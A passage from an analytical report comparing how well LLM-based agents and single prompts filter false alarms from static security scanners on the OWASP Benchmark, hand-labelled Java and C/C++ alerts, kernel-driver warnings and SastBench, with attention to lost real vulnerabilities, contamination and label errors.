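Xiong and Zhang tested only one setup on the 1,415 vulnerable programs, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, because it had removed the most false alarms. The agent finished 1,411 of the programs and wrongly dismissed 314 of those (22.25%) as false alarms.

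The losses varied widely across kinds of weakness. The study gives a loss rate for nine kinds. The counts below are those rates multiplied by the number of programs, except for the combined last row, which was calculated by subtraction.

| Kind of weakness | Real vulnerabilities judged | Dismissed | Share lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SQL injection | 272 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Cross-site scripting | 246 | 1 | 0.4% |
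| Command injection | 126 | 3 | 2.4% |
| LDAP injection | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| XPath injection | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| Weak hashing | 129 | 109 | 84.5% |
| Weak cryptography | 127 | 98 | 77.2% |
| Trust boundary violation | 83 | 64 | 77.1% |
| Insecure cookie | 36 | 18 | 50.0% |
| Path traversal and weak randomness | 350 | 18 | 5.1% |

In the five injection classes at the top, which here include cross-site scripting, the agent lost 7 of 686 real vulnerabilities. LDAP injection, one of the five, targets queries to a directory of users or devices. Four other classes account for 289 of the 314 losses but only about a quarter of the vulnerable programs. One of these is trust boundary violation, in which a program stores untrusted data where other code assumes data is safe, such as in a user's session.

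According to Xiong and Zhang, judging these four classes often requires knowing how strong an algorithm is, how the program is configured or what an attacker could do. The agent sometimes treated a real flaw as a mere departure from best practice, and sometimes assumed a protection that did not exist. The first error follows from the benchmark's labels, which count an outdated hash function as a real weakness even in a tiny test program where it may offer an attacker nothing. A reviewer who cares about exploitability could reasonably dismiss that alert, though a company that has banned the hash function would still want to see it. The same defence does not apply when the agent assumes a protection that does not exist.

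Models can also err on weak cryptography by keeping false alarms. Most of the models that Iranmanesh and colleagues tested with an enriched prompt dismissed almost no false alarms in this class, as did GPT-5 with Xiong and Zhang's plain prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, by contrast, dismissed more than three-quarters of the real weaknesses. A low loss rate in this class may therefore mean only that a model keeps nearly every alarm.

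### Better judgement or more dismissals

No other setup was tested for whether it kept real vulnerabilities, so it is unknown how many Claude Sonnet 4 would have wrongly dismissed with the plain prompt. SWE-agent may have removed more false alarms because it analyzed the programs better, or because it was more likely to dismiss any alert, real or false.

The published figures show that SWE-agent was better than the plain prompt at telling real vulnerabilities from false alarms in two classes, command injection and weak randomness. This holds even if the plain prompt kept every real vulnerability, which is the assumption most favourable to it. The comparison adds the percentage of false alarms removed to the percentage of real vulnerabilities kept, so chance gives 100% and a perfect filter 200%. For command injection, the plain prompt would total about 170% under that assumption, compared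 with 196% for SWE-agent. For weak randomness, the plain prompt could reach at most 152%, while SWE-agent reached at least 187%, even if all 18 losses in the table's last row were in this class.

The same calculation doesn't show whether SWE-agent or the plain prompt did better on the whole benchmark. SWE-agent's rates for removing false alarms and keeping real vulnerabilities add up to about 171%. The plain prompt removed 77% of the false alarms, so it would have to keep about 95% of the real vulnerabilities to match that total. For weak hashing, SWE-agent kept only 16% of the real weaknesses, so its total would have been 116% even if it had dismissed every false alarm.

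Other single-prompt systems have achieved retention rates above 95% on these programs. Grok 4 kept 99% in the tests by Iranmanesh and colleagues. Wagner, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models*, removed about 62.5% of the false alarms in data from the OWASP Benchmark without missing a real weakness. These results don't show how Claude Sonnet 4 would have performed with Xiong and Zhang's prompt, but they make it unsafe to assume the agent's overall judgement was better.

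Ameen and colleagues call their system, QASecClaw, a multi-agent system, but the model that judges the alerts receives only the flagged files and can't open others, so it works like a single prompt. The model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, reviewed Semgrep's alerts in batches of 15 files. It removed 496 of 560 false alarms (88.6%) and kept 1,233 of 1,273 real vulnerabilities (96.9%). Those rates add up to 185%, well above SWE-agent's total.

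That does not make it the better filter, since the model and the alerts were both different. In this run, Semgrep raised no false alarms about cryptography, hashing, randomness or cookies, so keeping every alert in those classes was correct. Network problems also affected both rates, because 10 to 15 of roughly 122 batches failed and QASecClaw is designed to keep all the alerts in a failed batch. This keeps the false alarms as well as the real vulnerabilities.

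Still, QASecClaw kept 129 of 130 real cases of weak cryptography, so a filter that tends to keep such alerts can avoid heavy losses in that class. Trust boundary violations were difficult for both systems. QASecClaw dismissed all 26 false alarms of this kind, but also 33 of the 68 real vulnerabilities that Semgrep had found. Those 33 were most of the 40 real vulnerabilities it dismissed in total. Ameen and colleagues suggest that the model applied a stricter definition than the benchmark does, and they recommend special instructions or examples for this class.

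### The effect on a list of 1,000 alerts

Half the programs in the OWASP Benchmark are vulnerable, while real scanner output contains a much higher proportion of false alarms. The table applies the two systems' overall rates to a hypothetical list of 1,000 alerts, 90 of them real, which is close to the proportion in Ghost Security's scans.

| | Alerts left to review | False alarms left | Real vulnerabilities kept | Real vulnerabilities lost |
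|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 1,000 | 910 | 90 | 0 |
| SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 127 | 57 | 70 | 20 |
| QASecClaw | 191 | 104 | 87 | 3 |

SWE-agent shortens the developers' list of alerts by 87%, and more than half of the remaining alerts are real, compared with 9% before. However, 20 of the 873 alerts it dismisses are real vulnerabilities. Someone checking the dismissed alerts at random would have to read about 44 to find one of them. At QASecClaw's rates, developers would have 64 more alerts to review, but 17 of those 20 vulnerabilities would stay on the list, a trade that many security teams would accept.

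The mix of weaknesses matters at least as much as the choice of system. SWE-agent would be expected to lose about one of the 90 real vulnerabilities if all were injection flaws, and about 76 if all were weak hashing. Its overall loss rate of 22% is an average over the benchmark's mix, and it could do much better on a web application with many database queries and little cryptography. Xiong and Zhang conclude that such agents should support human decisions rather than suppress alerts automatically.

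### Whether the models already knew the answers

Version 1.2 of the OWASP Benchmark has been public since 2016, with its answer key in the same repository as the code, so a model could have learned the answers in training. Xiong and Zhang tested for this by giving each model only a program's name, such as BenchmarkTest00171, and asking whether the program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. A model that called every program vulnerable would also be right 51.6% of the time, so the models showed no sign of having memorised the key.

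The test can't rule out that a model recognises the benchmark's stock constructions, such as the list with "safe" and "moresafe", once it sees the code, even if it can't connect a name to a label. Xiong and Zhang also searched all 15,636 run logs for phrases such as "training data" or "I've seen this before" and found no mention of earlier exposure. This is weaker evidence, because a model can use what it remembers without mentioning it. Their best safeguard was a separate test on C and C++ code whose fixes were newer than Claude Sonnet 4's training data, where SWE-agent kept its advantage.

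An agent with web access could also look up the answers while it works. Xiong and Zhang checked for this by running OpenHands with and without a browser on 50 randomly chosen completed cases. It made 41 correct dismissals with web access and 43 without. A difference of two cases is too small to interpret, but a large benefit from web access would have shown up.

If the answer key were still in the repository, an agent with search access could find it without using the web. SWE-agent is unlikely to have relied on the key, because it dismissed 314 real vulnerabilities.

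### What small test programs can show

The main advantage of purpose-written programs is that their flaws are reliably known. NIST (2025), which has a collection of more than 450,000 test programs, explains that engineers can use code with known bugs to estimate which kinds of bug a tool finds, how often it raises false alarms and which programming constructs it can handle. The OWASP Benchmark is also large enough to compare twelve setups on the same alerts and to show how results differ between kinds of weakness. A sample of 50 alerts from real projects would have been too small to show that an agent discards 1% of real injection flaws and 84.5% of real weak hashing flaws.

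The programs are a poor guide to how well a filter will work on a company's code. OWASP says most of them are considerably simpler than real applications. The relevant code is usually in one short file, sometimes with a helper class or a configuration file, so an agent rarely has to search far. Benchmark results could therefore understate the value of giving an agent tools, because a plain prompt that includes the flagged file already contains most of the evidence. They could also overstate how well agents investigate, because the agents don't have to search a large repository.

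The benchmark's false alarms also have a narrower range of causes than those in real projects. Many of its harmless programs replace the attacker's text with a fixed value along the way, so a careful reader can prove from the code that the attack fails. But in the CodeQL alerts that Sajadi and colleagues reviewed, more than half of the false alarms involved where the code runs or whom the project trusts. The benchmark can't test whether a filter understands these factors, because its small servlets have no users, administrators or deployment.

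Artificial code can also contain clues that make a test easier. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, objects that in many test suites almost any odd-looking piece of code is a genuine flaw, unlike in ordinary software. The OWASP Benchmark avoids the simplest form of this problem, since nearly half of its odd-looking programs are harmless. But a reader can still use the odd code to work out where to look. Few programmers would add three items to a list and delete the first just to select a fixed word, so a model that notices this has found what the program was written to test. Conventional scanners also benefit from artificial code. Feiglin and Dar cite earlier research showing that these scanners tend to detect deliberately inserted vulnerabilities but do poorly on naturally occurring ones.

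When researchers tested the same filter on both the benchmark and real-world code, good benchmark results did not reliably carry over. In tests by Wagner and colleagues, the removal rate fell from about 62.5% on the OWASP data to 33.85% on a real-world set. Gemini 2.5 Pro's removal rate fell even further in tests by Iranmanesh and colleagues.

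## Results on alerts from real projects, labelled by hand

Alerts from real projects don't come labelled, so someone has to read each one and decide whether it is correct. This is slow, so the samples are small. Xiong and Zhang labelled 50 alerts from Java projects and 50 from C and C++ projects. On the Java alerts, the agents' advantage over a plain prompt was uncertain and depended on the model. On the C and C++ alerts, an agent removed more than twice as many false alarms as a plain prompt without discarding more correct alerts. Much of that gain may come from one kind of alert that has little to do with security.

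### Fifty alerts from Java projects

The Java alerts come from Vul4J, a public collection of 79 reproducible vulnerabilities in 51 repositories, including the Spring and Struts web frameworks and the Jenkins build server. For each vulnerability, it has a copy of the project that still contains the flaw. CodeQL raised 3,426 alerts on these copies. The average was 43 per copy and the median was 16, so a few copies produced a large share of the total. Xiong and Zhang drew 50 of these alerts at random, which came from 26 projects and 16 CodeQL rules.

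The researchers first compared the 50 alerts with the published fixes. They counted an alert as real if a fix had changed the method containing it and the CWE type matched. This settled two alerts. The first author, who had six years of experience in security and programming, judged the other 48 by studying the CodeQL rule, following the data through the code and asking other experts in doubtful cases. This took about 20 hours, or 25 minutes per alert. In the final labels, 31 alerts were false alarms and 19 were real vulnerabilities.

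The three models and four setups were the same as on the OWASP Benchmark. Xiong and Zhang report the results as percentages of the runs that finished, which leaves out up to nine alerts per setup. The counts in the table are the ones that reproduce those percentages.

| Underlying model | Setup | False alarms removed | Real vulnerabilities kept |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Plain prompt | 19 of 31 (61%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
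| | Aider | 23 of 30 (77%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| | OpenHands | 21 of 31 (68%) | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| | SWE-agent | 18 of 28 (64%) | 14 of 19 (74%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | Plain prompt | 21 of 31 (68%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| | Aider | 17 of 31 (55%) | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| | OpenHands | 12 of 31 (39%) | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| | SWE-agent | 15 of 29 (52%) | 17 of 19 (89%) |
| GPT-5 | Plain prompt | 24 of 28 (86%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
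| | Aider | 25 of 27 (93%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| | OpenHands | 28 of 30 (93%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| | SWE-agent | 25 of 28 (89%) | 10 of 19 (53%) |

The study's abstract highlights a false-alarm removal rate of "up to 93.3%". GPT-5 with OpenHands achieved that rate, but it kept only a third of the real vulnerabilities. GPT-5 dismissed most alerts in every setup, and with OpenHands it dismissed 40 of the 48 it judged, including 12 real ones. The share of false alarms removed and the share of real vulnerabilities kept add up to 127%, compared with 129% for GPT-5 with the plain prompt, so there is no sign that OpenHands made the model better at telling real alerts from false ones.

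Claude Sonnet 4 with OpenHands removed 68% of the false alarms and kept 89% of the real vulnerabilities. Only 2 of the 23 alerts it dismissed were real vulnerabilities. Most security teams would prefer this filter, although the GPT-5 setups removed many more false alarms.

SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, which removed the most false alarms on the OWASP Benchmark, removed 64% of them here, compared with 61% for the plain prompt, and kept the same number of real vulnerabilities. Aider kept more real vulnerabilities and removed more false alarms than the plain prompt, even though it stops after one round.

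DeepSeek Chat's results changed the most. With the plain prompt, its removal and retention rates add up to 110%, hardly better than the 100% expected from dismissing alerts at random, and it dismissed 11 of the 19 real vulnerabilities. With the three frameworks it dismissed between none and two, and the sums rose to between 139% and 144%. On the OWASP programs, by contrast, the frameworks had only made DeepSeek keep more false alarms. The model's tendency to report other problems in the code may have helped on the real projects, because a model that reports problems everywhere also keeps the real alerts. But that tendency alone would lower removal about as much as it raised retention, whereas with OpenHands removal fell by 29 points and retention rose by 58.

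The study's F1 scores, calculated with false alarms as the positive class, do not show this improvement. DeepSeek scored 0.67 with the plain prompt and between 0.56 and 0.68 with the frameworks, so by this measure the tools helped it little or not at all.

### How far 50 alerts can be trusted

With 19 real vulnerabilities, a single verdict moves the retention rate by about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval shows how much of a result could be luck by giving a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The usual formula is unreliable on small samples. *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for evaluating language models, tested several alternatives by simulation and found that Bayesian intervals and the Wilson formula remain reliable.

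Wilson's formula gives these ranges for some of the Java results:

| Setup | Removal, 95% interval | Retention, 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4, plain prompt | 44–76% | 51–88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 50–81% | 69–97% |
| DeepSeek Chat, plain prompt | 50–81% | 23–64% |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 24–56% | 83–100% |
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 79–98% | 16–56% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the ranges with and without OpenHands overlap on both rates. The difference is two more false alarms removed and three more real vulnerabilities kept, which another 50 alerts could easily reverse. DeepSeek's gain in retention is too large to attribute to chance, as is the difference between GPT-5, which dismisses too many alerts, and the more cautious setups.

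These ranges account only for sampling error. They assume that the labels are right and that the models and the annotator used the same criterion. The second assumption is doubtful because the annotator did not require a flaw to be exploitable. Only two of the 19 real alerts matched a vulnerability that had been reported and fixed. Some of the other 17 may accurately describe harmless code, and a model could reasonably dismiss those alerts.

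That could explain part of GPT-5's poor retention. In the ZeroFalse tests, the same model kept all 23 real vulnerabilities from other Java projects, where the labels came from published fixes. ZeroFalse also used a much more detailed prompt and a different set of alerts, so the difference in labels is only one possible explanation.

Xiong and Zhang acknowledge another consequence of labelling alerts one by one. An agent can correctly conclude that the reported flaw does not exist, but keep the alert because it found a different, real security problem in the same code. This counts as an error, although a developer might have found the warning useful.

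### Fifty alerts from newer C and C++ projects

The models may have seen Vul4J's vulnerabilities and fixes in training, since these were already public when the collection appeared in 2022. For their second sample, Xiong and Zhang chose five C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software with unusual input. They picked projects with material newer than Claude Sonnet 4's training data and labelled 50 of the 804 alerts that CodeQL raised on them.

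Two people independently labelled the 50 alerts this time. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.725, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed on about 43 alerts if both called a similar share false. The final labels were 22 false alarms and 28 real alerts.

In this sample, 56% of the alerts are real, whereas at most 30% of the findings in the scanner output that NIST examined were true security findings. The share is probably higher here because many CodeQL rules for C and C++ concern code quality, and an accurate alert about quality counts as real.

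Xiong and Zhang tested only one agent on these alerts, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, along with several prompts that used the same model without an agent. They warn against reading the results as a ranking of agents or models for C and C++.

| Setup | False alarms removed | 95% interval | Real alerts kept | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain prompt | 8 of 22 (36%) | 20–57% | 27 of 28 (96%) | 82–99% |
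| SWE-agent | 21 of 22 (95%) | 78–99% | 27 of 28 (96%) | 82–99% |

This is the study's clearest result in favour of an agent. The agent removed more false alarms than the plain prompt, with no overlap between their ranges, and kept as many real alerts. It made two errors in 50 alerts, against 15 for the plain prompt. The age of the material also makes it unlikely that the agent was recalling published answers.

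The same agent with the same model had gained almost nothing on the Java alerts, so something about the C and C++ alerts must have suited it. Xiong and Zhang ran further experiments to find out which of the agent's abilities mattered.

### Taking abilities away from the agent

In an ablation study, Xiong and Zhang removed four abilities from SWE-agent, one at a time, and measured how much worse it performed without each one. The abilities were reading files other than the flagged one, working over several turns, checking its reasoning with tools, and reading configuration files. Xiong and Zhang attribute the agent's gain mainly to the first two, "cross-file navigation and multi-turn interaction", rather than to having more code in view.

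Without the ability to read other files, the agent failed on 26 of the 48 alerts it had previously judged correctly, the largest drop of the four. In all 26 cases it answered "unknown" rather than giving a wrong verdict. A team would keep those alerts on its list, so it would not lose any real vulnerabilities, but it would not save any work either.

The restricted agent was right about at most 24 alerts, even if it corrected both of its earlier errors. The plain prompt, which also contained only the flagged file and an outline of the repository, produced 35 correct verdicts, so a model with one file can settle many more of these alerts than the restricted agent did. Part of the drop must have occurred because the agent did not give verdicts without access to other files, and the experiment therefore overstates how much necessary evidence those files contained.

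**Working over several turns.** When limited to one turn, the agent lost 14 correct verdicts and removed only 9 of 22 false alarms, down from 21 and close to the plain prompt's 8. Twelve of the 14 lost verdicts were on alerts about unused variables, and these account for the entire fall in removals. The agent removed nine of the other ten false alarms in both settings, so the fall is weaker evidence that the loop itself matters than it first appears.

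The one-turn version also saw less code: for these alerts, it received only a window around the line that declares the variable. Whether a variable is unused depends on the rest of the program, as in the mpv case, so that window was not enough to judge the alert. Because the one-turn agent lacked both the later turns and the relevant code, its failure does not show which of the two it needed.

Xiong and Zhang do not list the ability to check with tools among the main causes of the gain. For an alert about an unused variable, little is left to calculate once someone has found where the program uses it.

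The agent scored higher without the ability to read configuration files than with it. The full agent had made only two errors, so the improvement is at most two alerts, which is well within the range of chance. The sample therefore gives no evidence that configuration files mislead an agent or that reading them helps. Reading them clearly can help on the OWASP programs, where a settings file may determine which encryption algorithm a program uses.

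### The agent's files in a single prompt

In the most informative comparison, Xiong and Zhang used no agent but put the files that SWE-agent had opened for each alert into a single prompt for the same model. This prompt removed 8 of the 22 false alarms (36.4%), the same number as the plain prompt without those files. This suggests that missing files were not the only reason the plain prompt did worse than the agent.

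The agent also clearly outperformed two other single-prompt methods, one in the style of LLM4SA and one with additional context. Xiong and Zhang conclude that the advantage comes from gathering evidence step by step, and that a larger block of code is no substitute.

The same-files result is good evidence for the second half of that conclusion. It also fills a gap left by the one-turn ablation. Here the model had the code but still kept many false alarms under the plain prompt, so missing files cannot be the main reason it kept them in this sample.

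It is weaker evidence for the first half, because "step by step" covers several things that an agent does differently, such as searching. A search for a variable's name returns a handful of lines, and if one of them uses the variable, the alert is false. A model that receives the same source files in full has to find that line among hundreds or thousands of others.

If the gain comes from searching, the agent's judgement over many rounds contributes little to it. A prompt that listed every line mentioning the variable should work nearly as well, and an ordinary program could compile that list with very little computation. No such shortcut exists for alerts where the agent must read one file to learn which to open next. The OSS-Fuzz results do not distinguish between these two kinds of alert.

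A less likely cause is that an agent writes more intermediate reasoning than a model that answers once. Debate and repeated answers mostly failed to help in the tests by Deshapriya and colleagues. They tried both methods on 118 coding-style warnings from two rules that the models had found difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 63% to 47% when several copies of it debated each warning, and to 61% when the most common of five answers was used. Both methods raised o4-mini's accuracy by a few points, too little to rule out chance.

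### Twelve alerts from one rule

The twelve unused-variable alerts make up more than half of the false alarms in the OSS-Fuzz sample. GitHub's *Unused static variable*, the reference page for the rule behind them, describes a check for variables the program never accesses. The page gives the rule the severity "recommendation", assigns it no security severity and tags it with "efficiency" and "useless code". It suggests deleting the variable to make the code easier to read, after checking that the variable isn't unused because a case was forgotten.

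A filter that can dismiss such alerts saves developers some irritation. Dismissing them does not show that it can decide whether an attacker's input reaches a dangerous operation, whether a check in another file holds on every path, or whether a flaw is useful to an attacker. Errors on these alerts are also unusually harmless, because wrongly dismissing a correct one would normally leave an unneeded variable in the program and would not hide a vulnerability.

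The repetition also weakens the statistics. Wilson's formula assumes that each alert is a separate test, but a method will probably get all twelve right if it can look up a variable's uses, and most of them wrong if it can't. The agent's removal rate is therefore more uncertain than the range of 78–99% suggests. The agent removed nine of the ten remaining false alarms, which gives a range of 60–98%.

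The plain prompt's result on those ten alerts is missing, and the totals fit two possibilities. If it failed on the same twelve unused-variable alerts as the one-turn agent, it removed 8 of the other ten, one fewer than the full agent, and 12 of the full agent's 13 extra removals come from a single rule about tidiness. If it dismissed some of the unused-variable alerts, it removed fewer than 8 of the other ten, and the full agent's advantage is broader.

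Results on hand-labelled samples often depend this heavily on the mix of rules. Deshapriya and colleagues labelled four sets of Java warnings, and the best model's F1 score ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 across the sets. Two of the sets came from the same scanner, PMD, and o4-mini judged 95% of the warnings correctly in one and 63% in the other. In the first, a rule about missing comments produced 105 of the 139 warnings, and the model got 101 of them right. In the second, 45 of the 117 warnings came from a rule that discourages code from reaching through one object into another, and the model got 21 of those right. The code also differed, since one set used short snippets from Stack Overflow and the other used the Apache Tomcat web server. Either average would be a poor guide to how well the model would do on another team's code and rules.

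### Two hundred warnings about kernel drivers

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* reports a larger comparison, on alerts that do bear on security. The researchers also tried other filters on EVIDENT's 200 kernel-driver warnings, which concern memory and integer errors. They took the labels from the case analyses in two earlier papers and checked them again by hand.

One of these filters was Codex, a general coding agent from OpenAI, running GPT-5.5. For each warning, Codex received the scanner's report and could search and read the complete kernel source. It could also abstain if the evidence was insufficient. A second version had the same access but was also instructed to prioritize avoiding missed bugs. BugLens, a system built to filter such warnings, retrieves code from the repository and also leaves the verdict to the model.

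| Method, all with GPT-5.5 | False alarms removed | Confirmed bugs kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex | 124 of 160 (78%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Codex, told to be cautious | 123 of 160 (77%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| BugLens | 127 of 160 (79%) | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| EVIDENT | 102 of 160 (64%) | 40 of 40 (100%) |

Codex discarded 18 of 40 confirmed bugs, while SWE-agent discarded 1 of 28 real alerts in the OSS-Fuzz sample. An outdated model or missing access is unlikely to explain Codex's losses, because GPT-5.5 is newer than Claude Sonnet 4 and Codex could read any file in the kernel. The kernel warnings were harder to judge, because ruling out every value and path that could trigger an error takes much more work than finding one use of a variable. The researchers did not test a plain prompt, so their results do not show whether Codex's tools led it to keep more or fewer real bugs.

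The cautious version kept seven more bugs and removed only one fewer false alarm. It used the same model and files, so Codex had dismissed some of those bugs because of its threshold for rejecting alerts, not because it couldn't find the evidence. Anyone comparing an agent with a plain prompt therefore has to check that both received equally cautious instructions.

One scanner reported 39 of the 40 bugs. All 39 are in the kernel's sound drivers or in drivers for a common type of chip connection, which limits their variety. Several may share a pattern, so a model that misjudges the pattern would wrongly dismiss all of those bugs as false alarms.

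The kernel study also documents an error in hand labelling. One driver checks a value's upper limit just before the flagged line, but the value's declaration elsewhere shows that it can be negative. A large negative number passes the check and can turn into a positive number above the limit when the program stores it in a smaller type. The check makes the warning look like an obvious false alarm, and both an earlier model-based filter and a human reviewer dismissed it, although the manufacturer had already issued a fix. If only one person had labelled the alert, as with most of the Vul4J alerts, every model that made the same mistake would be credited with a correct dismissal.

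## Results on SastBench, a large set built from published vulnerabilities

SastBench, which Feiglin and Dar released in January 2026, has 2,737 entries. Labeling that many alerts by hand would take one person more than six months of full-time work at the pace of Xiong and Zhang's annotator, who spent 25 minutes per alert. Feiglin and Dar instead had a program assign the labels by combining published vulnerabilities with scanner findings that are probably harmless. The best of the twelve setups they tested had an MCC of only 0.148, and giving a model tools hardly changed its score. The labels are probably much of the reason for the low scores, so the scores are weak evidence that agents are bad at triage.

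Feiglin and Dar work at Rival Labs, part of the security company Rival, which has published the benchmark's code on GitHub. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a report on software for monitoring agents, describes agents that the company runs itself. Rival therefore has a commercial interest in how people measure such agents, and low scores for general-purpose models could make specialised products look more necessary. All twelve setups use other companies' models, whether in a simple agent written for the test, in a public framework or without tools.

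### How a program assigned the labels

Feiglin and Dar took the real cases from CVEs in the US National Vulnerability Database that link to a specific code change on GitHub. They kept only CVEs reported after February 2025, which they say is later than the training data of every model tested, so that a model could not recall the answer. This produced 299 cases.

To collect false alarms, the researchers ran the free edition of Semgrep on each project as it stood before the fix. They presumed a finding was a false alarm if its CWE number differed from that of the fixed vulnerability. They then deleted every finding inside a function that contained a known vulnerability, including vulnerabilities fixed elsewhere in the project's history. That left 2,438 presumed false alarms, which nobody reviewed by hand.

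An entry in SastBench can contain several findings, because Feiglin and Dar grouped all findings with the same CWE number in the same version of a project. The agent gives one verdict for the whole group, so the label "false alarm" is right only if every finding in the group is harmless.

Each agent works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the complete repository. It receives the CWE number and the location of the suspicious code, can explore freely, and returns "true positive" or "false positive". The entries cover 38 languages and 139 kinds of weakness, far more than the other agent experiments, which used Java, C and C++ samples.

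### The scores

Most of the setups use ReAct, a basic form of the agent loop. The tools let the agent read a file, list a folder, search for a symbol and look up a short hint about a CWE number. Feiglin and Dar included the CWE lookup mostly as a distraction. The removal and retention rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall and the size of each class.

| Underlying model | Setup | Removal | Retention | MCC |
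|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ReAct, expert prompt | 65% | 58% | 0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReAct, expert prompt | 45% | 72% | 0.110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ReAct, basic prompt | 56% | 59% | 0.096 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 28% | 87% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ReAct, basic prompt | 57% | 57% | 0.084 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | ReAct, basic prompt | 66% | 46% | 0.083 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No tools | 42% | 69% | 0.072 |
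| Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenHands | 28% | 79% | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek R1 | ReAct, basic prompt | 52% | 54% | 0.042 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReAct, basic prompt | 53% | 48% | 0.007 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | ReAct, basic prompt | 56% | 42% | −0.011 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | ReAct, basic prompt | 74% | 24% | −0.020 |

The published precision, recall and accuracy for mini-SWE-agent, a smaller relative of SWE-agent, can't all be right for the full 2,737 entries. They do fit a subset in which about 8.5% of the entries are real vulnerabilities. The removal rate in the table is calculated assuming such a subset, so it should be read with caution. The published F2 and AUC columns are unusable. The F2 scores match the formula for F0.5, which gives more weight to precision instead of recall, and the AUC values for a set of simple classifiers lie between 3 and 5, although an AUC can't exceed 1.

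Even the best setup would be of little use to a security team. It dismissed 125 of the 299 real vulnerabilities and kept about 1,030 entries, 174 of them real. A developer would read about six entries for every real vulnerability instead of nine. The three worst setups did no better than dismissing entries at random.

### What the tools and the prompt changed

Without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro received only the flagged lines, whereas Xiong and Zhang's plain prompt included the whole file. It still scored almost as well as it did with tools. With tools, it dismissed about 410 more entries, roughly 370 of them false alarms and 38 of them real vulnerabilities. Real vulnerabilities made up 13% of the entries it had kept without tools, so dismissing 410 of those at random would have lost about 52. By that comparison, the tools helped only slightly.

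The difference in MCC, 0.072 against 0.084, is too small to interpret. With 2,737 entries, chance typically moves an MCC by about 0.02, and more if entries from the same project resemble one another. Feiglin and Dar ran each setup only once because of the cost, so nobody knows how much the scores would change on a second run.

The prompt had a larger effect. The basic prompt is a single sentence asking the agent to decide whether a potential vulnerability is a true or false positive. A researcher with security knowledge wrote the expert prompt, which is several pages long, with the help of a language model. It tells the agent to follow data from its source to the dangerous operation, to check that a protection covers every case, and to cite the file and line for each piece of evidence. It also includes a warning that an empty search result does not prove that code is safe.

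With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the expert prompt raised the removal rate by about 8 points and the retention rate by 2. The MCC rose from 0.084 to 0.148, a bigger gain than tools had brought. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 39 more real vulnerabilities but also about 260 more false alarms, and its MCC rose by only 0.014. The prompt mainly made Claude less likely to dismiss findings, real or false, although Feiglin and Dar describe both agents as much improved.

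The size of Gemini's gain may also depend on where the advice in the expert prompt came from. Some of the pitfalls it lists are unusually specific, such as the handling of brackets in internet addresses. If the researcher collected them from errors on SastBench's own entries, part of the gain comes from tuning the prompt to the test. Feiglin and Dar also did not give the expert prompt to the model without tools, so they never compared the best agent with a single prompt that had equally good instructions.

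Among the general coding frameworks, OpenHands with Gemini kept 79% of the real vulnerabilities but removed only 28% of the false alarms. Its MCC was 0.047, lower than Gemini's without tools. Mini-SWE-agent removed about the same share of false alarms and kept 87% of the real vulnerabilities. Both did far worse than SWE-agent did on the OWASP Benchmark, where false alarms remained on only 6.3% of the harmless programs, though that test used a different model.

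### Real vulnerabilities among the false alarms

SastBench would mislabel a real flaw that nobody had registered, as would the automatic count by Sajadi and colleagues. It would also mislabel a flaw whose CVE entry did not point to the right code change. An agent that recognised either as real would lose points.

In July 2026, shmulc, a blogger who works on AI at the application security company Apiiro, found such a case. shmulc rechecked 15 hand-picked entries for *Two Open Models vs the Security Benchmark That Humbles the Frontier* and found that one of the "false alarms" was an obvious SQL injection in WeGIA, a web application for charities. The program inserted text from a web request directly into a database query. *CVE-2025-53091* (2025), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as critical and lists it as exploitable without logging in. All three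 models that shmulc tested classified it as real in every setup.

Dar later found signs that the problem is more widespread. For the *Taxi* report of November 2026, four agents judged SastBench again, and all four disagreed with the label on 574 entries. Independent errors would have produced about 120 such entries. One PHP repository supplied 265 of the 574. It also accounts for 803 of the benchmark's 2,737 entries, or 29%, because SastBench includes it at 42 points in its history.

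SastBench labels only 5% of that repository's entries as real vulnerabilities, but the agents called 58% of the entries vulnerable. Dar says the code the agents cited looks exploitable, and that some of it puts request values directly into database queries. Dar suggests that the labels may be wrong, or that the benchmark may count flaws that predate a given change as false alarms. Either problem would penalise agents for correct answers, and the repository makes up more than a quarter of the test.

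After Dar excluded the repository, all four agents were still wrong about 309 of the remaining entries. About 65 would be expected if their errors were independent. The models may share weaknesses, or more labels may be wrong.

The agents' accuracy also varied greatly by subject. All four correctly judged only about a quarter of the entries on network encryption, and did equally badly on front-end issues, such as scripts that a page loads without an integrity check. Of their verdicts on front-end entries, 88% were "vulnerable". They correctly judged nearly nine in ten of the entries they identified as third-party code or as code that never runs in production.

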